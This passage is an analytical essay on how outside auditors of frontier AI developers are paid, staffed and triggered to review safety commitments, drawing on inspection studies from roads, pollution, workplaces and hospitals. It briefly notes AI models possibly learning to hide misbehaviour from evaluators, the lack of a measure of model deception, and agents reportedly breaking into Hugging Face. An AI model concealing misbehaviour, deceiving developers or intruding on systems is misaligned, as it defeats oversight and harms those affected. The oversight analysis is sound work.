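Outside Gujarat, the evidence on individual features comes from comparisons that researchers did not randomise. Some of the evidence on payment comes from credit ratings. A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, although some agencies charge investors instead. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose work Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by bond issuers probably had more business at stake. A general difference in the agencies' methods could explain why their ratings differed, but would not easily explain why they differed more in those cases.

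Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one rating agency that both assessed securities built from bundles of debt. The internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the size of the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. This suggests that a commercial evaluator should separate the people who win contracts from those who write the findings.

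Either an international brand or the factory that supplies it may pay for an audit of the factory's working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid, and also when an individual auditor had visited the factory before. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest, so payment may not explain the whole gap. The finding about repeat visits complicates the choice of AI evaluators, because familiarity with a company is one of an evaluator's main strengths.

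US financial auditing is an example of checking auditors while the companies they audit still choose and pay them. After the Enron scandal, a 2002 law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the US markets regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed.

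The Board also inspects foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments have refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares foreign auditors the Board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's financial controls. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that inspection raises *s*, the chance that someone exposes an auditor's silence.

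### How AI evaluators earn their living

AI evaluators depend on philanthropy and on payments from developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

METR accepts no fees from developers, but it does receive free computing power and access to unreleased models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it acknowledged that these incentivize "a cordial relationship" with AI companies. For METR, *V* in the inequality above is therefore mostly the value of future access. An evaluator limited to public models would lose much of what makes its work distinctive.

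METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic's risk reports in public several times. This is good evidence that dependence on access has not silenced METR, but weaker evidence that it has not softened METR's criticism.

Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm would place evaluators inside Anthropic, but another part of Accenture already works with Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this. Anthropic has since written that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it would still have a commercial reason to want customers to feel confident about Anthropic's models.

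Critics distrust the philanthropic money too. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of them share board members and advisers and grew with donations from the effective altruism movement, which has made AI risk one of its main causes. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI, the institute that promotes AI auditing, has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage told Kahn that these people "would love to see more accountability", but some of them may also own shares whose value depends on how the public sees their employer.

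It is less clear which way philanthropic money would bias an evaluator. A client that pays for an audit wants a clean report, but a foundation that gives money because it fears AI might prefer an alarming one. Shared funders are therefore a reason to worry that evaluators will overlook the same things, but are not in themselves evidence that evaluators go easy on developers.

### Job offers, friendships and a small field

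Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated evaluation organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI at the start of 2026. They put METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The field has grown since, but Fathom's chief executive told NPR in the autumn that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

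Developers often recruit the same people as evaluation organisations, with offers those organisations struggle to match. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a personal reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if their current employer has none. Staff also move from developers to evaluation organisations. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

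Some of the ties are personal. METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) praises METR's candour but argues that the rules for accountants would probably force it to withdraw from work on Anthropic. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the client would normally have a conflict.

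METR says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills it needs against potential bias. This may be the best it can do in such a small field, but it leaves METR to judge its own conflicts. The evaluators' own forum wrote AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluations, so that isn't an outside rule either. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access.

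The METR reviewer who had declined a job at Anthropic disclosed the offer, but on Bak-Coleman's reading, an evaluator could follow AEF-1 without asking its reviewers about pending offers. Asking would take almost no effort, so it is hard to see a good reason not to require it.

### Five ways to change the incentives

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence. They do recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American accounting board. The table combines their ideas with the features tested in Gujarat. Its cost estimates are based on one audit a year at AAL-2, the second of four assurance levels, for each of the twelve developers with a published safety framework. The estimates use the minimum price of $1 million per audit, so the real costs would probably be higher.

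| Design | What it changes | Rough yearly cost | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The developer cannot pick a lenient auditor | No extra fee, but each new team needs time to learn the company | Some specialisms have very few evaluators |
| Pooled levy | The auditor's income does not depend on pleasing the client | $12 million | The developer still controls access |
| Licensing, with one audit in five repeated | Silence becomes riskier | $2.4 million for the repeats, plus the licensing body | Removing one auditor could leave a gap |
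| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if the audit misses a risk | $12 million, which developers would repay through premiums | The insurer's interest stops at the policy limit |
| Government examiners | The developer cannot dismiss the examiner | £66 million for the UK institute, which does much else besides | Pay is low and political pressure possible |

Random assignment worked in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms did much the same job. AI evaluators are more specialised. SecureBio tests biological risks and Apollo is known mainly for its work on deception, so a lottery for a biology audit would have very few evaluators to choose from. A new team also has to learn how a company's systems work, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this takes a long time. Given the evidence that repeat visits make factory auditors more lenient, a fixed term of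 a few years followed by a compulsory change would be a sensible compromise.

A pooled levy would be cheap compared with what frontier developers spend, and would help commercial evaluators most. It would do little about METR's problem, because METR already takes no fees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. A contract that guaranteed access for several years, whatever the evaluator published, would remove some of the same pressure without a law, if the company kept to it.

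Licensing tries to deter dishonesty by penalizing it, without removing the temptation. Brundage and colleagues want the licensing body to be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation, and suggest that it could judge quality by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This is essentially Gujarat's back-check. If repeats covered one audit in five and always exposed silence, *s* would be 0.2, and the auditor with $3 million at stake would report a breach as long as exposure would cost it more than $15 million. But the body might hesitate to disqualify the only team able to test for a particular risk, which would make the threat of revocation less credible. A register that checked auditors' credentials but not their work would barely change *s*.

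An insurer that covers a developer has to pay if something goes wrong, so it should want an accurate audit. Insurers are already interested. Brundage told Kahn that the AI Underwriting Company donated to AVERI because it saw the value of auditors checking compliance with its own standards. But under a policy with a $500 million limit, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $1 trillion. It therefore has little financial reason to distinguish among the worst outcomes, which are the main reason for auditing frontier developers. An insurer also has no obvious reason to publish what it finds. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Insurance-led audits could easily do the same if the public never saw the results.

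Government examiners are the most clearly independent of the company, especially where they have legal powers to enter its premises and demand records. Gyges argues that METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. But examiners answer to a government that may want its own AI industry to succeed, and civil service pay makes it hard to keep people whom developers want to hire. Brundage and colleagues prefer a body outside the civil service partly because it could pay more.

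### Whether there are enough experts

One objection to all of these designs is that too few people can do the work. Staffing would be tight but not hopeless. If each of the twelve developers hosted a team of six, as Anthropic does, the teams would need 72 people, and repeating a fifth of their work would take about 14 more. If the field has 300 specialists, those 86 people would be a little under a third of it, but some of the 300 work for governments or have other duties.

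Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the supply of auditors further. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with those they assess. Barring everyone who has ever worked at a frontier developer would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems.

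But not everyone on an audit team needs that background. Brundage suggests mixing staff from accounting firms, computer security companies, AI safety nonprofits and universities. Someone with no history in AI can check whether a manager signed an exemption or whether a log has gaps. Former insiders could advise the team on where to look, while people who have never worked for the developer and have agreed not to join it for some years write the final wording of the findings.

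## Whether outside inspection improves compliance: evidence from other regulated fields

An independent audit is worth having only if it makes the company behave better. Nobody can yet measure whether audits do this for frontier AI developers, because in-depth outside reviews of them began only in 2025. Inspectors have visited factories, public works and hospitals for much longer, and researchers have sometimes been able to compare inspected sites with similar uninspected ones.

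Inspectors tend to visit workplaces that have had trouble, so inspected workplaces often have more injuries than others even if inspection helps. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes, which can make inspection look more effective than it is. Studies of randomly assigned inspections avoid both problems and deserve the most weight.

### Visits decided by chance

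Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with money from a national development programme. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the programme had awarded the money but before building began, Olken told the 283 study villages in randomly chosen subdistricts that they would certainly be audited. The other 325 villages kept the 4% chance.

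Olken measured the result independently of the auditors. Engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. He also built four short test roads to learn how much material normally disappears without theft, for example when sand blows off a truck.

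In villages without a promised audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one, a difference of 8.5 percentage points. If audits had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The evidence is stronger when the estimate includes culverts and retaining walls, but one analysis of the roads alone puts the gap at 4.8 points. Olken estimates the reduction at about eight points, or roughly 30% of the missing money.

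The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made. Auditors visited some villages both during and after road construction, and others only afterwards, when it was too late to change the road. Missing spending fell by about the same amount in both groups.

A separate experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a more disappointing result than the one on private auditors. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested whether more visits from the state's own pollution inspectors would make plants cleaner. They randomly chose 481 of 960 highly polluting plants for extra inspections and left the other 479 to the regulator's usual practice. Each chosen plant got one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year, according to J-PAL, a network of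 researchers who run randomised trials. The regulator had no say in which plants received these visits.

The programme more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, half get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be dirtiest may get ten. The extra visits were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimate that inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

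The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that these inspections each led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it could expect to prevent the most.

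The same three researchers had earlier found a similar effect in California, where the state regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 others. Levine (2012) reported in House subcommittee testimony of the same title that inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period they studied.

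The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names, so they had to find comparison firms themselves, matching by industry, region and size. The study therefore falls short of a randomised controlled trial, which is what Levine called it. The US Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate" for this reason, noting that the comparison group might include firms that Cal/OSHA had selected but not visited. However, injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, and the result closely matches the later federal one.

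Levine and his co-authors also checked whether inspections harmed the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had gone out of business, against 5.6% of the others, and the researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales. But the 95% confidence interval for sales ran from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 9%, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of sales.

### Why extra visits helped some places more than others

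| Study | How researchers formed the groups | Main effect | Does compliance save the violator money? | What a violator risked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olken, village roads | Chance, by subdistrict | Missing spending fell by about 8 points from 27.7% | No | Public embarrassment, a lost election, rarely prosecution |
| Duflo and colleagues, factory pollution | Chance, by plant | Compliance rose slightly | Rarely | Closure or loss of power, mostly for extreme pollution |
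| Johnson and colleagues, US workplaces | Chance, for some inspections | 9% fewer serious injuries | Often | Fines and orders to fix hazards |
| Levine and colleagues, Californian workplaces | Chance for the inspected firms, matching for the rest | 9.4% fewer injuries | Often | Fines and orders to fix hazards |

Employers have their own reasons to prevent injuries. The firms in the California study paid an average of about $25,000 a year in workers' compensation costs, so a 26% cut saves them about $6,600 a year before counting lost production. Levine notes that an inspection might help just by telling an employer about a hazard or reminding managers to think about safety. By contrast, a factory that installs a filter usually saves no money by doing so, and its owner already knows about the smoke before an inspector points it out.

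Where breaking the rule is profitable, the effect of inspection depends much more on what happens to violators, as the earlier deterrence condition implies. Olken raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100%, but this cut the missing money by only 30%. Evidently, breaches were unlikely to be reported, and the consequences of exposure were small. Auditors found fault with 90% of the villages, but mostly over paperwork, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts, which would rarely support a prosecution.

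Villagers could impose a penalty because auditors read their findings aloud at an open meeting. Olken's estimates suggest that audits cut missing spending to about 6% in villages whose head faced re-election within two years. This comparison is weaker than the main one because election timing was not randomized, but the result fits the theory well.

Gujarat's regulator could impose far heavier penalties than a village meeting could, but it seldom used them on plants only slightly over the limit. A second or third inspection changed very little at those plants because the expected penalty stayed close to zero.

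Even continuous measurement achieves little if nobody acts on it. In Surat, a city in Gujarat, researchers tested monitors that send a factory's emissions data straight to the regulator. 3ie (2020), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, reports no difference in emissions between plants in the programme and comparison plants. One likely reason is that the regulator had no set method for using the data. Another is that plants in both groups were installing monitors, which would hide any effect. An AI developer that gave outsiders a live feed of its safety monitoring could have the first problem if nobody had agreed which readings require a response.

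These explanations fit the results, but researchers came up with most of them afterwards. The studies also took place in three countries and concerned theft, smoke and injuries, so they cannot show how much of the difference in results comes from penalties, targeting or the violators' own interests.

### Voluntary programmes and accreditation

AI safety frameworks look more like Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry started in 1989, than like any of these inspections. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association therefore required every member to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

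The codes told companies to reduce waste but not by how much. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had not done so by the time *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the results.

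King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. To compare plants of different sizes and types, they weighted emissions of each chemical by toxicity and calculated how far each plant's total was above or below the level predicted from its size and line of business. They found no evidence that members of Responsible Care improved faster than other companies. Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to be members.

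The researchers suggest that membership can work as a smoke screen. If outsiders cannot tell how well members perform, a careless company gets the same credit for joining as a careful one, and then has less reason to improve. The study controlled for size, public visibility and fixed differences between companies, but it wasn't an experiment, and companies that join may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure. It also measured routine emissions, not the accidents that had frightened the public.

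By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King lists outside checks among the features of successful schemes, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. He also says that a federal report credited his research with helping the programme to improve. Comparing emissions before and after the reform would not easily isolate the effect of the outside checks, because the management rules changed too.

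People who favour self-regulation often cite American nuclear power, where a government regulator backs up the industry's own inspections. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute sends teams that include staff from other plants to review each operator, and generally keeps the results confidential. King and Lenox report that it twice showed its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

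Every American nuclear operator takes part in these peer reviews, so there is no good comparison group. The industry's later safety record could owe as much to government inspectors, better equipment or experience as to the reviews. The reviews are therefore stronger evidence that competitors can examine one another in depth than that such examination prevents accidents. Rival AI developers would find such reviews harder than electricity companies do, because a visiting engineer could learn how to build a better competing product.

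Hospitals allow a comparison between private and public inspection because most American hospitals choose accreditation by a private body, usually the Joint Commission, while state inspectors review the rest. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) studied 4,400 hospitals, 3,337 of them accredited, using data on more than 4.2 million patients over 65. Death rates did not differ between the two groups, and accredited hospitals had only slightly fewer readmissions, Crist reported for Reuters Health.

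This result suggests that private accreditation is not much better than a state survey, at least for the outcomes Lam and colleagues measured. It is weak evidence on whether hospitals need inspectors, because both groups had them. Pellegrini (2019) objects that studies should measure the outcomes accreditation aims to improve. He cites a count of 170 published articles, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and only four were negative. But this count weights careful and poor studies equally, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that found no effect.

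Voluntary schemes can also look successful because of whom they admit. OSHA reports that members of its Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise workplaces with good safety records, have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages. Levine points out that a below-average injury rate is a condition of membership. If 100 average firms tried a method that does nothing, some would have fewer injuries after two years by luck, and if only those could join, the members would appear to have improved. Similarly, if AI developers that invite embedded evaluators have fewer incidents, the reason may be that they were more careful to begin with.

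### Good behaviour on inspection days

The American government measures air quality at many sites only once every six days, on a public schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that air quality was significantly worse on unmonitored days. The gap came from brief cuts in pollution on monitored days, mainly when a city was at high risk of breaking the legal limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. The American Economic Association notes that the counties with the largest gaps tend to have a lot of mining or wood product manufacturing.

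Some local agencies seem to have gone further by stopping their pollution monitors at convenient times. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021; published in a journal in 2026) developed a statistical test for this pattern. They applied it to more than 1,300 American monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters that fitted the pattern. An auditor could similarly check whether a developer's logging outages coincide with risky training runs more often than chance would explain.

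Taking pollution monitors away from local officials may not be enough to ensure accurate readings. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper on China, examines cities whose monitors are run by outside firms. The choice of firm was unrelated to a city's economy or environment, and firms did not serve their home cities. But some cities then bought other services from the firm that ran their monitors, and measured pollution dropped around the time they signed. As its title indicates, the paper favours the explanation that these contracts compromised the monitoring, though real clean-up work under the contracts could also produce a drop. Random assignment of AI auditors therefore needs to be paired with a rule against selling other services to the companies they audit. Such a rule would cover arrangements like Accenture's two lines of business with Anthropic.

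Unannounced visits help, but they may still change behaviour only briefly. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared death rates at 1,984 hospitals during surprise surveys with those in the three weeks before and after. Rates were slightly lower among patients admitted during the surveys. The hospitals evidently could do better, and did so while surveyors were present. This is an argument for evaluators who stay for months, as METR's team at Anthropic does, since staff will find it harder to keep up unusually good behaviour for that long.

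### How certified products failed

Three well-known scandals show how a company can pass every required check and still sell something dangerous or illegal. They are famous because the checks failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often checks fail.

Volkswagen's software could recognise emissions tests because the procedure was public and hardly varied, and it turned up the pollution controls during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where one model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The researchers had no inside access and needed only to measure the cars under conditions Volkswagen had not prepared for.

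The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, even though a German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, had repeatedly approved its quality system. The company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence, and the auditors mainly reviewed procedures and documents. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. A laboratory test of a few implants taken from hospital shelves could have revealed it much earlier.

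The US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees because the company's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the regulator. Late in development, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software considerably more powerful, and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not find out. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. AI developers also know their systems better than their evaluators do, and they change those systems far more often than manufacturers change aircraft, which strengthens the case for having audit findings expire when a model changes.

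### What carries over to frontier AI

In most cases where outside checks worked or researchers caught evasion, someone had a measurement that the inspected party could not easily manipulate. Olken used core samples, Levine and his colleagues used insurance claims, and Zou used satellites. AI has a few equivalents, such as computing records from a cloud provider and planted test requests, but there is not yet an outside measure of how likely a model is to deceive its developers.

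Inspections can raise the number of recorded injuries by improving record-keeping. Levine avoided the injury logs that firms keep for OSHA because inspectors often find them incomplete and order firms to improve them. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. The same will probably happen at AI developers. If recorded incidents rise in the months after evaluators arrive, the most likely reason is that staff are recording incidents they previously left out.

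The small number of frontier developers makes coverage much easier. OSHA and its state partners can visit fewer than 1% of about 8 million workplaces, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), so most employers can expect to wait decades for an inspector. Twelve developers with published frameworks could all have evaluators at once. This largely removes the need to choose which company to visit, which mattered so much in Gujarat, but an auditor still has to choose what to examine among thousands of systems, projects and logs inside each company.

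The evidence from Gujarat and OSHA suggests letting auditors follow their suspicions and using random samples mainly to catch problems nobody suspected. This counts against agreements that fix the questions in advance, such as the one under which Apollo is testing four claims at OpenAI.

Narrow audits may also shift misconduct to areas the auditors don't examine. Officials in Olken's audited villages gave more road-building jobs to their relatives, something the auditors did not check. He cautions that the relatives might have been better workers, but the result at least suggests that one kind of corruption replaced another. A developer whose released models get all the scrutiny could likewise take more risks with models that only its own staff and agents use.

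Olken also tested whether ordinary villagers could do the checking. He sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, which raised attendance by about 40%, and in some villages he added anonymous comment forms. Neither measure reduced missing spending much on average, but the forms did help when they were handed out only by schools, without involving village officials. Developers' employees are in a similar position to those villagers, and a reporting channel is likely to be most useful to them when it bypasses the managers whom the reports may concern. This is a further reason to worry about OpenAI choosing the staff Apollo may talk to.

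Penalties are the condition that carries over least well to AI. Developers do have some reasons to welcome inspection. They want to protect their model weights from theft, for example, and Anthropic had nothing to gain from leaving its bioweapons filters off for contractors. The California result is encouraging for lapses of that kind, because an inspector pointing out the problem may be enough to get it fixed. It is much less relevant to a promise to delay a profitable release, where the developer, like the factory in Gujarat, has a financial reason not to comply.

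Publication can be part of the penalty, as the village meetings were. The villagers could see the road, knew who had built it and could vote the village head out. Readers of a redacted report on an AI company know much less and cannot vote its leaders out, although customers can leave and employees can quit.

The hardest thing to transfer is the method of finding out whether any of this works. Workplace injuries are common enough to count. Suppose that six of the twelve developers had inspectors and six did not, and that each uninspected developer had a 5% chance of a serious incident every year (an invented figure). If inspection reduces incidents by a share *δ*, then a trial with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance has an 80% chance of detecting the reduction once the uninspected group has had roughly

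$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(2-\delta)}{\delta^2}$$

incidents. If inspection halved the risk, *n* would be about 47. Six developers would have 0.3 incidents a year between them, so the trial would take more than 150 years. To detect an effect as small as California's 9.4%, it would need over 5,000 years.

Researchers will therefore have to count smaller and more frequent failures, such as unlogged sessions, unanswered alerts and tests that finished late. It is uncertain whether these predict disasters. In Indonesia, villages that scored one standard deviation higher on the auditors' paperwork checklist had 5.5 percentage points less money missing. The auditors' scores for the physical condition of the road did not predict missing money.

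## When a commitment should be reviewed

A developer can answer every alert on time and pass every inspection while following rules it wrote for much weaker models. Those rules need to be reviewed, but a company preparing a release has little reason to review them unprompted. A review trigger, which can be a fixed date, a capability measurement or an incident, obliges the company to do so.

| Trigger | What starts the review | Evidence | What the review should produce | How it fails |
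|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The calendar | Whatever the developer has learned since the last review | A written verdict on each commitment, even if nothing changes | Models and safeguards drift between dates |
| Capability measurement | A model reaches a set level, or the developer expects one to | Test results, trends, forecasts | A decision on stronger safeguards, and on whether the tests still work | The tests miss the crossing |
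| Incident | A breach, an accident or a near miss | Logs, interviews, a reconstruction of events | The cause, the repair, and a decision on whether the rules should have prevented it | The lesson comes after the harm |

### Fixed dates

Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months, covering the models in use on a date no more than 30 days before publication. The company has to state whether its models have crossed any threshold and which safeguards have changed. It must also review whether its decisions to begin using models in-house since the last report still seem reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists five groups of changes to the policy itself.

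Reviewing a commitment on a fixed date means nobody has to notice a problem first, but much can change between reviews. The August report covered models in use on 15 July. By the end of October Anthropic had finished training two more, according to The Indian Express, and the six-month limit for the next report was still more than three months away.

Anthropic's rules require it to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. But the 30 days start at that determination rather than when the model is created, so a company that is slow to decide has longer to publish.

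Outside review adds more time. The policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, 83 days after the report came out and 113 days after the date the report covered. METR was doing a much larger investigation at the same time, which probably explains the delay, but it also took until 8 May to publish its review of the February report.

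### Capability measurements

A capability trigger should waste less effort, because the review comes when something has changed. But it works only if somebody recognises the change. If METR was right to suspect that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold for automated AI research by 15 July, the company's declaration on 10 November came almost four months late.

Anthropic warns investors that this could happen again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the company may fail to recognise a future acceleration in time. The company is also considering policy changes to preserve human control over frontier model development, so the approaching threshold has at least prompted a review.

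It is less clear whether the declaration also triggered an outside review. Anthropic must obtain at least one full outside review whenever a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses this threshold. But the November declaration concerned future models, so on a literal reading Anthropic has met the threshold and may not yet have to obtain a review. METR is reviewing Anthropic's work anyway, but a trigger should make it clearer when a review is required.

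The developer usually decides whether a model has reached a capability level that calls for extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around such levels, and the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited outside accountability.

### Incidents

Incidents supply evidence that no test can, because they show what a system did when the consequences were real. They also get attention. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on how AI is changing the company's research, reports that documented weeks of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. The growth picked up significantly after the company responded to an attack in which its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

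A developer that waited for serious incidents would also review its commitments only about once in 20 years, at the 5% yearly chance assumed earlier for an uninspected developer. Near misses and minor breaches therefore have to trigger reviews too. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, investigates the reports and updates its board every quarter. The policy promises corrective action if a report proves true. It would be better still if Anthropic also asked each time whether the rule itself was the problem, since people often break a rule because it no longer fits their work.

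A period without reported incidents is weak evidence that models are behaving well, because they may have learned to hide their misbehaviour, as METR warned after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. If they have, a rule that requires a review after a reported incident would not prompt one.

### How far capability grows before new rules apply

Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months, that reviews come every *T* months, and that a developer needs *L* months after a review to put new rules into practice. The old rules then stay in force for *T* + *L* months after the review that produced them was complete. Over that time capability grows by a factor of

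$$G = 2^{(T+L)/d}$$

If capability doubles every four months and a revised commitment takes two months to adopt, annual review leaves 14 months between one review and the adoption of the next revision. In that time, capability doubles three and a half times, growing about 11-fold. The growth is 4-fold with review every six months and about 2.4-fold with quarterly review.

A developer can also start from the growth it is willing to accept, *g*, and work back to the longest interval:

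$$T \le d\,\log_2 g - L$$

A developer must review at least every six months to keep capability growth below 4-fold, and every two months to keep it below 2-fold. No interval is short enough to keep growth below about 1.4-fold, because capability grows that much during the two months that adoption takes. Each week a developer saves on adoption allows another week between reviews, so having safeguards ready in advance can help as much as reviewing more often.

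Two months for adoption is a plausible assumption. Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. According to Mathur, Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where only a few months separate the leading American companies.

The results depend heavily on *d*. This table keeps adoption at two months.

| Doubling time | Growth with quarterly review | With six-monthly review | With annual review |
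|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.6 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 5 months | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 months | 2.4 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 months | 3.2 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 2 months | 5.7 | 16 | 128 |

The formula treats growth as smooth, but capability increases in steps, one model at a time. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale. A review held a week before a large new model arrives could be out of date a week later. This is a good reason to have the arrival of a much stronger model trigger a review by itself, as Anthropic does for public releases.

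### What doubles, and how fast

The usual figures for *d* come from METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, gives four months for the chart as it stood before METR revised it in November. Four months is a reasonable central estimate, though three and five are also easy to defend.

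Task length is only a rough proxy for risk. Whether a model can help with a weapon may depend on one piece of expertise that has little to do with task length, and whether it will deceive its developers depends on how it tends to behave as well as what it can do. The success rate that matters also varies with the danger. An attacker who can try a hundred times needs far less than 50%, while a company that wants to hand over its research to a model needs much more. The 11-fold figure therefore measures the growth in the length of tasks models can handle since someone last checked the rules, not the growth in danger.

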